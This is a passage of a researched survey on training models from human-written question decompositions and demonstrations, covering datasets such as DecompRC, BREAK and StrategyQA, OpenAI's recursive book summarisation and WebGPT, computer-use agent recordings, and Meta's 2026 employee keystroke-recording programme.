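Ought used these projects to begin estimating how much data it would need to automate its participants' work. Earlier research on other tasks had found that halving a model's error on new examples requires multiplying the training data by a constant k. If k is 10, a model trained on 1,000 examples needs 100,000 to cut its error to a quarter. Ought found the same pattern in small decomposition tasks and used k to choose a format for its estimation questions. In the update, it did not give a value for k or estimate how many traces it would take to replace a participant.

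Ought ended the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and later used language models to help with research. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, January 2020) reported the film-review results. Wei Dai, a regular participant in discussions of AI alignment, later asked whether that had been the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and Ought had talked about further experiments.

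## Models trained on decompositions written by crowd workers

In 2019, while Ought was compiling its small set of estimation questions, question-answering researchers were collecting subquestions written by people. Their systems could find a fact stated in a single passage but struggled with questions that joined facts from several. If people showed how to divide such a question, an existing system might be able to answer the parts. The resulting datasets are closer than anything Ought released to a record of people choosing subquestions, although the researchers weren't trying to replace workers in a decomposition tree.

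### Three clicks on a question

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, built a system called DecompRC with only 400 human decompositions. They used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote from linked Wikipedia articles. They noticed that a subquestion is often a lightly edited piece of the original question, so their annotators clicked on words in the question instead of writing subquestions.

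One of the questions is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" An annotator first chooses the type of question. This one is "bridging", meaning that one part needs the answer to another. The annotator then clicks on the start and end of the phrase to resolve first ("the" and "MVP") and on its main noun ("player"). From these clicks, the software produces two subquestions for the annotator to inspect:

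1. Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?
2. Which team does ANS play for?

ANS stands for the first answer. One Wikipedia paragraph names Buddy Hield as the tournament's MVP, and another says he plays for the Sacramento Kings.

Min and colleagues trained each annotator one to one, in person, and supplied 100 worked examples for reference. Annotators skipped ambiguous questions and chose the most natural split when a question could be split in several ways. They annotated 200 bridging questions and 200 "intersection" questions, whose answers must meet two conditions. Comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, needed no annotation because software could find the two names.

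BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, then learned to predict the clicks. The task is small because there are only 560 ways to place three markers in order in a 14-word question, even if markers can share a word.

DecompRC scored 70.6 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. BERT trained on the whole questions scored 67.1. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant paragraphs supplied with each question, DecompRC's score fell to 59.1 and BERT's fell further, to 44.7. DecompRC also used HotpotQA's correct answers to learn which of several possible ways to split a question it should use, so these results aren't due to the 400 annotations alone. Without those answers it scored 61.7.

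Cutting up a question works only if its wording contains the steps. To answer "What country is the Selun located in?", a reader has to learn from one paragraph that Selun is in the canton of St. Gallen and from another that the canton is in Switzerland. The question doesn't mention a canton, so a worker has no word to click on for that step.

### Eighty-four thousand plans

In *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write out the steps for answering questions. Their dataset, BREAK, contains 83,978 decompositions of questions from ten existing datasets about texts, images and databases.

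Each step uses one of 13 operations, such as selecting a set of things, filtering it or counting it, and "#1" refers to the result of step 1. Workers on Mechanical Turk could use only words from the question (or other forms of them), 66 common function words and these references. For one question about an image, a worker saw the words "What color is the biggest sphere in the picture?" but not the picture, and wrote:

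| Step | What the worker wrote | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return spheres | Selects all the spheres |
| 2 | Return #1 that is the biggest | Keeps the biggest one |
| 3 | Return color of #2 | Looks up its colour |

An expert judged this correct but not fully broken down. Step 2 should have been two steps, one to find the size of each sphere and one to keep the largest.

To qualify, workers had to decompose at least eight of ten test questions correctly, and 64 people qualified. They earned $0.40 per question, or about $12 an hour, which works out to about two minutes per question. At that rate, the whole dataset cost about $33,600 and took 2,800 hours of work. Experts reviewed more than 9,000 decompositions during collection and kept only workers who were consistently right at least 90% of the time. The experts judged 97.4% of a final sample of 500 decompositions to be correct.

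Wolfson and colleagues then trained a neural network to turn a question into its steps, with a mechanism for copying words from the question. On new questions, its output matched the worker's exactly 15.7% of the time for the detailed decompositions and 8.3% for a coarser version meant for text. But when the researchers read 100 of its predictions, they found that 54% were right. For "How many objects other than cylinders are there?", the worker's steps were to remove the cylinders and count what was left, while the network's were to count all the objects, count the cylinders and subtract.

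### Why a plan isn't a trace

A BREAK worker writes the whole plan before anyone answers any of it. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the steps for the sphere question Q, a model p that learns from them is trying to raise

log p(s₁ | Q) + log p(s₂ | Q, s₁) + log p(s₃ | Q, s₁, s₂).

Unlike the formula for H′, this one does not condition on subanswers, so the model can learn to plan but not to respond to the subanswers it gets. For example, if the picture has no spheres, the plan still includes a step to find the biggest one.

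One of BREAK's incorrect decompositions shows how planning without seeing the answer to each step affects human workers too. The question asked for institutions that were private and founded after 1990. The worker's plan was to list those founded after 1990, list the private ones, and combine the two lists, which returns every institution that meets either condition. Someone who had seen the actual lists might have noticed a private university founded in 1950 and changed the plan.

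In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) ran BREAK's plans on HotpotQA one step at a time, with software inserting the model's answer to each step into the next. The researchers examined 50 answers marked as wrong. In 42% of cases the answer key was at fault, for example because it omitted another form of a name. In 40%, a mistake at an earlier step had carried through to the end, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the genuine errors. For instance, to find out whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands, the plan checks each band and combines the results. The model wrongly answered yes for Deerhunter, and no later step checked that answer.

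A worker in Ought's trees could have asked for a check, but neither BREAK nor DecompRC contains examples of a person deciding whether to ask for one.

### Questions that leave the steps unstated

The most demanding of the three datasets is StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). The obvious way to answer the title question is to compare when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented, but the question doesn't mention dates, so a worker has to supply that idea.

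Different people on Mechanical Turk did each part of the job:

1. A writer received a Wikipedia term and the answer "yes" or "no", then wrote a question with that answer and the facts needed to reach it.
2. Several language models tried the question, and the system rejected it if too many of them got it right. More than half of the questions failed this test.
3. Another worker saw the question, the answer and the writer's facts, and wrote the steps. For each step, this worker also named a Wikipedia page likely to contain the answer.
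4. Three more workers searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step.

Each complete example cost $4, and the whole dataset cost about $11,000. Nineteen people wrote the decompositions, which average about three steps. For the question of whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, the steps are to find out what kind of battery the car uses, what that battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave can get that hot.

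Showing workers the answer and the facts helped them avoid dead ends, such as listing everything Aristotle used. It also made their decompositions harder to imitate, because a model receives only the question and has to supply facts that the worker was given. When experts reviewed 100 of the decompositions, they thought 11% might depend on already knowing the answer.

Geva and colleagues trained BART, another pretrained language model, to write the steps. Its decompositions were grammatical and well organised, but it often applied a strategy to the wrong question. When asked whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, it proposed finding the depth of the sea, finding how deep a lifeboat can dive, and comparing the two. This strategy would suit a question about a submarine, but a lifeboat stays on the surface.

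### Quantity, freedom and disagreement

Dataset size is a poor predictor of how well a model will learn from the data unless we also know how much freedom the annotators had.

| Dataset | Human decompositions | What annotators supplied | What the trained model achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | 400 | Clicks on words in the question | Nearly as useful as human subquestions in a small test |
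| BREAK | 83,978 | Steps in a restricted vocabulary | 54% of 100 sampled predictions correct |
| StrategyQA | 2,780, of which 2,290 for training | Steps in any words, using outside knowledge | Well-formed steps, often with the wrong strategy |

DecompRC needed the fewest examples because its designers had already decided what a split could look like. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022) wrote decompositions for 50 questions from each of eight datasets and trained BART on them, but the model overfitted and produced nothing meaningful. A few hundred examples can be enough to teach a model where to cut a sentence, but apparently not how to write subquestions freely.

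Min and colleagues tested DecompRC on 50 bridging questions with subquestions from different sources. Its F1 was 65.4 when it was trained on 200 annotations, 69.4 with 400, and 70.8 when it used subquestions that people wrote freely. Doubling the annotations seems to close most of the gap to the human-written subquestions, but each question is worth two points, so the four-point gain amounts to about two questions.

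BREAK has several times as many examples as H′ needed to imitate a program, yet its model still got nearly half of the sampled plans wrong. This may be partly because BREAK's workers split questions on many different subjects. The model also used an older network design, without the extensive pretraining of BERT or BART, so a newer model might have learned more from the same examples.

Disagreement between annotators was a smaller problem than Ought's experience might suggest. Geva and colleagues had two workers decompose each of 50 StrategyQA questions. In 44 cases, both workers followed the same line of reasoning. In five cases they reasoned differently, and in the remaining case one worker had merely restated the question's wording as steps. Both workers reached the same final answer in all 50 cases.

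Several conditions made it easier for the workers to agree, though. If the second worker saw the same materials as the first, both had the answer and the writer's facts. Most questions needed only a few steps. BREAK's restricted vocabulary and DecompRC's rule about skipping ambiguous questions removed other sources of variation. People comparing two transit plans would have none of these constraints and could agree much less often.

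### Human-written and model-written steps compared

All four groups tested whether an answering system does better with a person's steps than with a model's.

| Test | No steps | Model-written steps | Human-written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues: 50 bridging questions (F1) | – | 65.4 to 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Wolfson and colleagues: HotpotQA, steps used only to search Wikipedia (F1) | 43.3 | 49.3 | 52.4 |
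| Wolfson and colleagues: HotpotQA, steps answered one by one (F1) | 43.3 | 37.7 | 44.6 |
| Geva and colleagues: StrategyQA, steps used to search Wikipedia (accuracy, %) | 63.6 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
| Patel and colleagues: HotpotQA (F1) | 32.1 to 32.7 | 14.1 | 49.5 |
| Patel and colleagues: DROP, questions with arithmetic on a passage (F1) | 22.8 to 25.6 | 3.8 | 66.1 |
| Patel and colleagues: SVAMP, school word problems (F1) | 2.0 to 7.4 | 17.4 | 58.0 |

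Human steps did better in every row, but the differences on StrategyQA and in the 50-question test are too small to mean much.

The two HotpotQA tests on BREAK are more informative. In the first, a system used the steps to find relevant paragraphs, and a reading model then answered the original question from them. The model's imperfect steps produced about two-thirds of the gain that human steps did. In the second, the system had to answer each step in turn, which is closer to how a tree works. The model's steps gave worse results than using no steps, and human steps barely helped. This was partly because the software had no procedure for some operations, including yes-or-no questions. The system without steps had also trained on HotpotQA, unlike the step-by-step reader.

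Patel and colleagues found the widest gaps. In the three tests in the table, a small reading model answered steps written by either the researchers or GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 often chose the wrong arithmetic. For a question about how many yards longer the longest touchdown pass was than the shortest, its last step was to find the greater number instead of the difference. Human-written steps also helped GPT-3 answer questions, raising its F1 on DROP from 53.0 to 78.2.

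This comparison favours the humans. The researchers wrote those steps themselves with GPT-3's strengths in mind, and a calculator did the arithmetic. GPT-3 had to learn the format from a few examples in its prompt, and the HotpotQA prompt had little room for them.

The value of human steps also depends on whether correct answers are available for training. Wei and colleagues compared how two models did on HotpotQA when they followed BREAK's human-written steps without training on HotpotQA, and when they were trained directly on its questions and answers. Direct training did better after between 100 and 250 examples for one model, and between 250 and 500 for the other. With all the available data, no way of adding the steps clearly improved the results. *Complex Reading Comprehension Through Question Decomposition* (2022) used a limited number of BREAK's annotations to train a model to write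 subquestions, then gave these to a reading model along with the original question. Wei and colleagues report that their own models did as well as this system or better on DROP without any steps, when both used only BREAK's questions.

The case for copying steps concerns questions that nobody can answer directly, so this doesn't undermine it. HotpotQA's writers had the answers in front of them, and training on a few hundred such answers can teach a model to split questions internally.

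### From writing steps to checking them

Researchers still use BREAK. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) turned it into a set of instructions for analysing how to solve a problem. But recent projects often have a large model write the decompositions, while people at most check them.

*Panini* (2026) used GPT-5 to split questions from an existing dataset. People then reviewed every result and removed those that were wrong, redundant or split too finely. *Panini* trained two much smaller models on the remaining 1,780 examples. *Experts are all you need* (2025) used 1,000 examples from GPT-4o to train a model to write subquestions, after testing several amounts of data. Both datasets are far smaller than BREAK, but their sizes aren't estimates of how many human traces a worker model needs. These models learned to imitate another model,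 whose habits are probably more uniform than those of 64 people.

The best recent measure of the quality of model-written decompositions comes from *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026). Its main experiments used decompositions that people had verified, so that bad ones wouldn't distort the results. To check whether a model could have written them instead, the researchers inspected 120 of its attempts, 20 from each of six datasets, and judged 103 (85.8%) valid. That is far above the 54% for BREAK's network in 2020 and below the 97.4% for BREAK's workers, though the questions and the standards of judgment were different.

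Even that rate could be a problem in a tree. If mistakes are independent, seven splits will all be valid only about a third of the time, though questions further down the tree should be easier to split.

Human decompositions may not be the best training target. *One More Question is Enough* (2025) describes a model trained to write subquestions for calculations in specialist fields, which wrote more useful ones than GPT-4o. The researchers argue that human annotators may not always recognise which steps a language model most needs. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to avoid the need for human decompositions, because supervised training would require so many of them. The researchers judged the subquestions by having another model use them to attempt the problem.

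*MoNaCo* (2025), by contrast, uses people both to decompose questions and to answer the subquestions. Its questions can require dozens of documents, too many for one person to go through. One question is whether people in the Midwest of the United States support same-sex marriage more than people in the Deep South. A skilled worker writes the plan in BREAK's notation, and workers then answer the simpler questions, such as which states belong to each region. Software uses their answers to generate the follow-up questions and combines the results. The records therefore contain human subquestions and human subanswers, as a trace does. But software handles everything after an answer arrives, so the records don't show what a person would have done next.

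## Models trained on paid workers' demonstrations

In 2021, OpenAI published two studies in which paid workers, unlike BREAK's, responded to the answers they received. In one, workers combined summaries of parts of a book into summaries of longer parts, much as a worker in a question tree combines subanswers. In the other, workers searched the web one command at a time, choosing each next step as a worker in a question tree must. Christiano worked on the book study and had suggested the web study.

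### A novel as a question tree

A worker needs over 12 hours to read a typical book and another hour to summarise it, so a large training set of whole-book summaries would be very expensive. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the job into pieces that each take minutes.

A program did all the splitting, cutting each book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 450 words, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible. A worker summarised each passage, another combined about a dozen of those summaries into one, and so on up to a single summary of the book.

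| Level | What the worker sees | Longest summary allowed | Number in a typical book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | One passage of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| First level up | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Second level up | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | A few |
| Top | The summaries that remain | 384 tokens | 1 |

Below the top level, the worker also sees as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as fit. Someone summarising pages 5 and 6 gets the text of those pages and the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. This gives them a little of the plot so far, which Ought's isolated workers would have had to ask for.

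Workers above the leaves see no text from the book. Wu and colleagues told them to judge a summary only against the text in front of them, so a worker who repeats a mistake from a lower-level summary has done the job correctly. So has the worker who adds 5,600 and 1,596 without checking where the 5,600 came from.

Because the program asks every subquestion, a model trained on these records learns only part of a worker's job. Of the terms in the training formula for H′, only the one for the final answer remains:

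log p(A | C, A₁, …, Aₖ),

where A₁ to Aₖ are the summaries from the level below, C is the summaries of earlier parts of the book, and A is the summary the worker writes. At a leaf, the passage takes the place of A₁ to Aₖ. A single model learns to do this at every level, which is easier than it sounds because every task in the tree is to summarise some text. Wu and colleagues thought a model could in principle also learn to split tasks, but left open whether that was feasible for hard problems.

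### Training from the bottom up

Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3 models of two sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They collected two kinds of data from the workers, about 100,000 examples in total:

- In a demonstration, the worker writes a summary, and the model learns to imitate it by behavioural cloning.
- In a comparison, the worker chooses the better of two summaries that the model wrote. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the summariser to get high scores from the reward model without moving too far from the cloned version.

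They began with the opening passages of each book. When the model's summaries of those looked reasonable, they added the task of combining summaries, and later they used the whole tree. They had no fixed rule for moving on and did so when they thought the model was good enough.

Training the model on lower-level summaries first saved the workers' time. Workers usually combined summaries written by a model, because having people write them all would have been prohibitively expensive, and they could do little with bad ones. The higher-level demonstrations therefore also included subanswers with a model's typical flaws, which competent people's summaries would have lacked. These subanswers never exactly matched the ones the model later produced, because each round of training changed its summaries. DAgger deals with the same problem by returning to the demonstrator repeatedly.

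Models trained only on the first part of the tree, which covers the opening passages and the single task of combining them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. They had not been trained on the top two levels, but the tasks there are similar to the ones they were trained on. Workers comparing transit plans would not have this advantage, since estimating the cost of a tunnel is a different job from deciding which neighbourhoods to serve.

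Wu and colleagues used the smaller model to measure how useful each kind of data was for the opening passages. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as cloning with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, reinforcement learning was clearly better than cloning with 20,000 demonstrations. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes including reading time, and a comparison took about 2 minutes because workers usually made three for the same passage. The data for reinforcement learning therefore took about 1,400 hours to produce, compared with about 2,200 hours for the 20,000 demonstrations.

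### Mistakes on the way to the top

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two workers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' summaries from 1 to 7.

The larger model did much better after reinforcement learning than after cloning alone, but on average its summaries still scored far below the workers'. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Workers' summaries sometimes got the same scores. The models' summaries often read like a list of events.

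The summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* clearly show the difference between the two kinds of training. The best one from the cloned model spends two of its eight sentences on a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, and never mentions that Obama won an election. The best one from reinforcement learning covers the 2008 victory, the Affordable Care Act and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. At each level, a worker or model has to decide what to leave out, and a minor character who is kept at several levels takes up space that should have gone to the election.

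Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step, because errors from every level below accumulated at the top of the tree. Some of those errors arose because the model saw each passage without the surrounding text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model summarised the passage as a proposal of marriage. Every later summary could repeat the mistake unnoticed, since nobody working above the lowest level sees the chapter. Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let workers look up the original text when summaries contradicted each other, but their models could not read enough text at once to do the same.

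Other losses occur even when no step contains a mistake. A growing resentment between two characters may be central to a novel even though each sign of it is too small to include in a summary of its own passage. A clue in a detective story may look unimportant until the last chapter. Better workers would also leave out such details unless somebody asked them to look for them.

Training on the upper levels was less successful. The last of the larger models trained on whole trees was noticeably worse at every level than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this or rule out a bug. One possible cause is that workers agreed less when combining incoherent summaries, so the training signal got worse towards the top. Another is that only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves, although leaves make up about nine-tenths of a real tree.

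The comparison with human summaries doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of decomposition, because the human writers had read the whole book. A fairer test of imitation would compare the model's tree with one filled in entirely by people. But filling in the 200 leaves alone would take one worker nearly 22 hours at 6.5 minutes each, longer than reading the whole book and summarising it.

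### A recorded web search

The second study recorded people choosing their own next steps. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions such as why societies consider certain words "bad". Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The model uses a web browser made entirely of text. It sees the question, part of the current page, a list of its past actions and some other information. It then writes one command:

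| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens another page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text appears |
| Quote | Saves an extract to use as a reference |
| Scroll, Top or Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing and starts the answer, or skips the answer if the question is nonsensical or controversial |

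After each command, the model starts afresh from an updated description, which is its only record of earlier steps. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the question and its saved quotes.

Contractors provided 6,209 demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser. The system recorded their commands, and the model learned to predict each command from the situation in which the contractor gave it. This was the closest anyone had come to Ought's 2017 plan to learn a function that maps a workspace to the next action. Like Ought's pointers, the commands show what the contractor had read.

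A contractor worked on the same question for about 15 minutes. By the tenth page, they remembered the first nine and perhaps had an idea of the answer, while the model had a list of commands and some saved quotes. If the contractor ignored a promising link because an earlier page had already contradicted it, the record shows the choice but may not show the reason. In Ought's design, each step went to a worker who arrived fresh, so someone would have had to write the contradiction down.

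Nakano and colleagues did not think this work would be straightforward to divide into much simpler tasks, though they thought it was promising to try. They went against the usual advice to keep annotation quick and repetitive. Their 56 contractors mostly had at least an undergraduate degree, completed a paid trial, and were paid by the hour rather than by the question. In surveys of those who completed at least 32 tasks, the great majority said the pay was fair and they had enjoyed the work, though a sizeable minority found it repetitive.

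The demonstrations took 15 minutes each, or about 1,550 hours in total. The contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of answers at about 10 minutes per pair, which took nearly 3,600 more hours. The top five contractors supplied about half of all the data, so the model learned in large part from the habits of a few people.

### Whether the copies beat their demonstrators

Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on the comparisons. They used it for reinforcement learning, as in the book study, and for best-of-n, which needs no further training of the browsing model. In best-of-n, the browsing model answers the same question n times, and the system keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest.

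| Larger model's answers | Compared with | How often judges preferred the larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The cloned model | 58% |
| Best of 64 attempts by the cloned model | The cloned model | 68% |
| Best of 64 attempts by the cloned model | The demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 attempts by the cloned model | The top-voted answers on Reddit | 69% |

These results allow a rough comparison of the cloned model with the people it copied. The 56% preference for the best of 64 attempts over the demonstrators means odds of about 1.27 to 1, and the 68% preference for it over a single attempt means odds of about 2.13 to 1. If odds combine as they do in chess ratings and in the reward model, a single attempt by the cloned model has odds of 1.27 ÷ 2.13, or about 0.6 to 1, against a demonstrator, so judges would prefer it about 37% of the time. The same calculation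 gives about 45% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

By this estimate, the model did worse than its demonstrators with imitation alone, and better than them when its answer was chosen from several attempts. Imitation alone also fell short in the book study, where the cloned models were the furthest from human quality. Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation alone to pass 50%, though they reasoned that it might if the model made fewer random mistakes than the people it copied.

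Neither study tests that exception well. A model can outperform its demonstrators by filtering out their random mistakes only if it has learned what they do well, and these models probably still made mistakes that no demonstrator would make. Lower temperatures, which helped the chess models outplay the people they copied, helped little here. The smaller cloned summariser did best on single passages at a temperature of about 0.6, and the web models used 0.8. Many different summaries of a passage can be good, so choosing the most likely wording at each point is not the same as taking a vote on whole summaries.

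The 56% also overstates the model's advantage in some ways. The model made 64 attempts at each question, while the demonstrator made one. A person who could write 64 answers and submit the best might easily beat the model. The reward model was also trained on the preferences of judges who followed the same detailed instructions as the judges in the final test, so it could favor answers the final judges were likely to prefer. The comparison with Reddit used new judges who had not seen those instructions, but the Reddit answers came from volunteers who often made little effort.

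Even so, improving the model with comparisons took less work than improving it with more demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's average score by 0.13 points, on a scale where judges prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time and one with a 0.13-point lead about 53% of the time. To beat the original cloned model 68% of the time through demonstrations alone, OpenAI would have had to double the dataset nearly six times, to around 350,000 demonstrations and almost 90,000 hours of work, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far. Best-of-64 reached 68% with 3,600 hours of comparisons, but it had to produce 64 answers to every question.

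Comparisons help because people can recognise a good answer that they would not have written. They also introduce problems that imitation doesn't have. If judges approve of answers with convincing references, training rewards the model for choosing such references even when they misrepresent the evidence. Reinforcement learning also made one of the book models more likely to open its summaries by saying that a character "reflects".

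Workers' judgments may be no more consistent than their demonstrations. When two of the web study's contractors compared the same pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time. StrategyQA's annotators agreed more often, but choosing the better of two similar answers may be harder than agreeing on an obvious line of reasoning.

Some of a trained model's limits do not come from its demonstrators. The web model could read and write because of GPT-3's earlier training on text, and it also inherited GPT-3's biases. It tended to accept whatever a question assumed. On a test of common misconceptions, it relied on an unreliable website to answer one question, saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The contractors had instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, but most of their demonstrations were for ordinary questions, where a search engine seldom puts such a page at the top.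 The model was still more truthful than GPT-3 without the browser, though less truthful than people.

### Recordings of people at their computers

By 2025, researchers were recording people using ordinary software instead of a specially built text browser. They wanted to train computer-use agents, models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click or what to type.

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks that people performed on their own computers, using more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The annotators, recruited through crowdsourcing sites and annotation companies, signed consent forms. They recorded themselves doing a task, described it, and could review and edit the recording before submitting it. Tasks averaged 18.6 steps.

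The recording of a task can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so software merges them into actions such as typing a word or dragging a file. To become a training example, each action also needs a screenshot from just before it. If the screenshot comes too late, the mouse pointer is already on the right button, and the model can learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore used the last distinct image before the pointer started to move.

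The resulting trace has the same form as a worker's. Given an instruction I, screenshots s₀, s₁ and so on, and actions a₀, a₁ and so on, the model learns

p(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ).

Unlike an isolated worker in a question tree, these annotators see the whole task, from the instruction to the final result, as WebGPT's contractors did. Models trained to imitate them would replace a person at a desk, who can change the plan halfway through because they know what it is for. The records contain little about how to hand part of a problem to someone with no background, or how to use an answer from someone whose work you can't see.

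After training on 27,000 of the recordings to predict only which action followed each screenshot, the model completed just 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks with automatic checks.

Wang and colleagues believed that the missing ingredient was reasoning, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write it. Given the person's action at each step, Claude wrote thoughts that could have led to it and checked whether the step was correct. They didn't train on the incorrect steps, but Claude could point out an earlier mistake in its thoughts for later steps and explain how to fix it. For this reason, they didn't ask annotators for perfect recordings.

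With these thoughts and several other changes, such as more than one screenshot as input, the model scored 9.8% on OSWorld after training on 7,000 recordings and 18.5% after training on 27,000. In a separate test that changed only the style of reasoning, Claude's longer and more self-critical thoughts raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

Wang and colleagues let people think as they normally do and had a model guess afterwards what they were thinking, whereas Ought had tried to limit unrecorded thinking. The guesses may be useful for training even if they are wrong about the person, but the resulting chain of thought should not be treated as one that a human endorsed.

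### Three hundred recordings and a stronger model

He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, needed far fewer recordings. Two people made 312 in one day, at about three minutes each. He and colleagues again used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fill in the thoughts. They then showed Claude the situation at each step of a recording and asked what it would do, collecting nine alternatives to the person's action. This produced 27,000 training examples, about 2,700 of which contained a person's action.

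They tested several versions on 141 Windows tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no extra training | 14.9% |
| Trained on the 312 human recordings, with thoughts added | 17.2% |
| Trained on Claude's own attempts at the same 312 tasks, ten for each | 26.2% |
| Trained on the human recordings plus Claude's nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself | 32.6% |

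Training on the human actions alone helped the model complete about three more tasks out of 141. Most of the improvement came from Claude's suggestions, but these helped much more when Claude started from situations that a person had reached. He et al. think Claude's own attempts made poorer training data because errors could build up over a whole task.

Their method reverses DAgger by having people reach the situations and a stronger model, Claude, choose the actions to take in them. Only a tenth of the actions came from people, so the trained model should have picked up more of Claude's habits than theirs. It scored slightly higher than Claude, but the difference was about five tasks, and Claude scored 35.4% when it had extra time to think. The comparison doesn't test whether the model could beat the two human demonstrators, who were not given the same tasks.

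The length of the recordings may have been another limit. When He and colleagues allowed 50 steps instead of 30, the model's score fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, mostly because it kept going after it had finished and undid its own work. They attributed this to the recordings, over 90% of which have at most 15 steps. But the original model, which had never trained on the recordings, also got worse with more steps, falling from 14.9% to 11.9%, so short recordings can explain only part of the drop.

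The best model in the OpenCUA study combined both approaches on a larger scale. It had 72 billion parameters and trained on more human recordings, plus 8,000 attempts by a system built around OpenAI's o3 model. It completed 45.0% of tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld and succeeded at least once in three tries on 53.2%. As with best-of-64, those extra successes could raise the score only if there were a way to identify which attempt had worked.

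For many computer tasks, reinforcement learning can use automatic checks in place of human comparisons. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 30,000 tasks with such checks on a platform that supports both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Both methods improved the open models trained with them. A question about which transit line a city should build has no automatic check, so training for that kind of work still depends on people's judgments.

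### Recording staff at work

In April 2026, Meta began to record its employees' ordinary work, rather than tasks that annotators perform for a dataset. According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, which drew on memos seen by Reuters, Meta's Model Capability Initiative would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications on US employees' computers and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta wanted its models to get better at actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

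Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents do most of the work and employees direct and review it. He wanted the agents to identify where people had felt the need to step in, so that the agents could do better next time. If Meta trained on those interventions, its data would be closer to DAgger's than to ordinary demonstrations.

Ordinary work produces far more data than paid annotation, but the data are harder to use. An AgentNet annotator writes down the goal of each task, but someone at work may answer a message, return to a spreadsheet and look up a figure for a third project without stating a goal for any of them. Oderinwale argues in *Automation's appetite for human traces* that such records are useful only if they leave out the noise of individual keystrokes but keep the context, and if somebody can work out the intention behind an action.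 She doubts that experts can supply that intention when asked, because their explanations of how they work are incomplete reconstructions.

Consent was also much weaker than for AgentNet. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that Meta employees who asked how to opt out learned that they couldn't. They had agreed to monitoring of their work devices when they joined the company. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* reports that US employers generally need only inform staff of such monitoring, while European rules are much stricter. Meta said that it would use the data only for training, not to assess performance, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. It was also preparing to lay off about 10% of its workforce.

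More than 1,500 people signed an employee petition against the programme. In early June, Meta told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, Meta paused the programme itself because it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that nobody knew how long the pause would last.

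Pauses and exemptions affect both what a model can learn and how employees feel about being recorded. People are most likely to switch off recording for confidential or delicate work, such as a dispute with a colleague or a decision about someone's pay. A model trained on the rest would have few examples of situations where a worker's judgment matters most.

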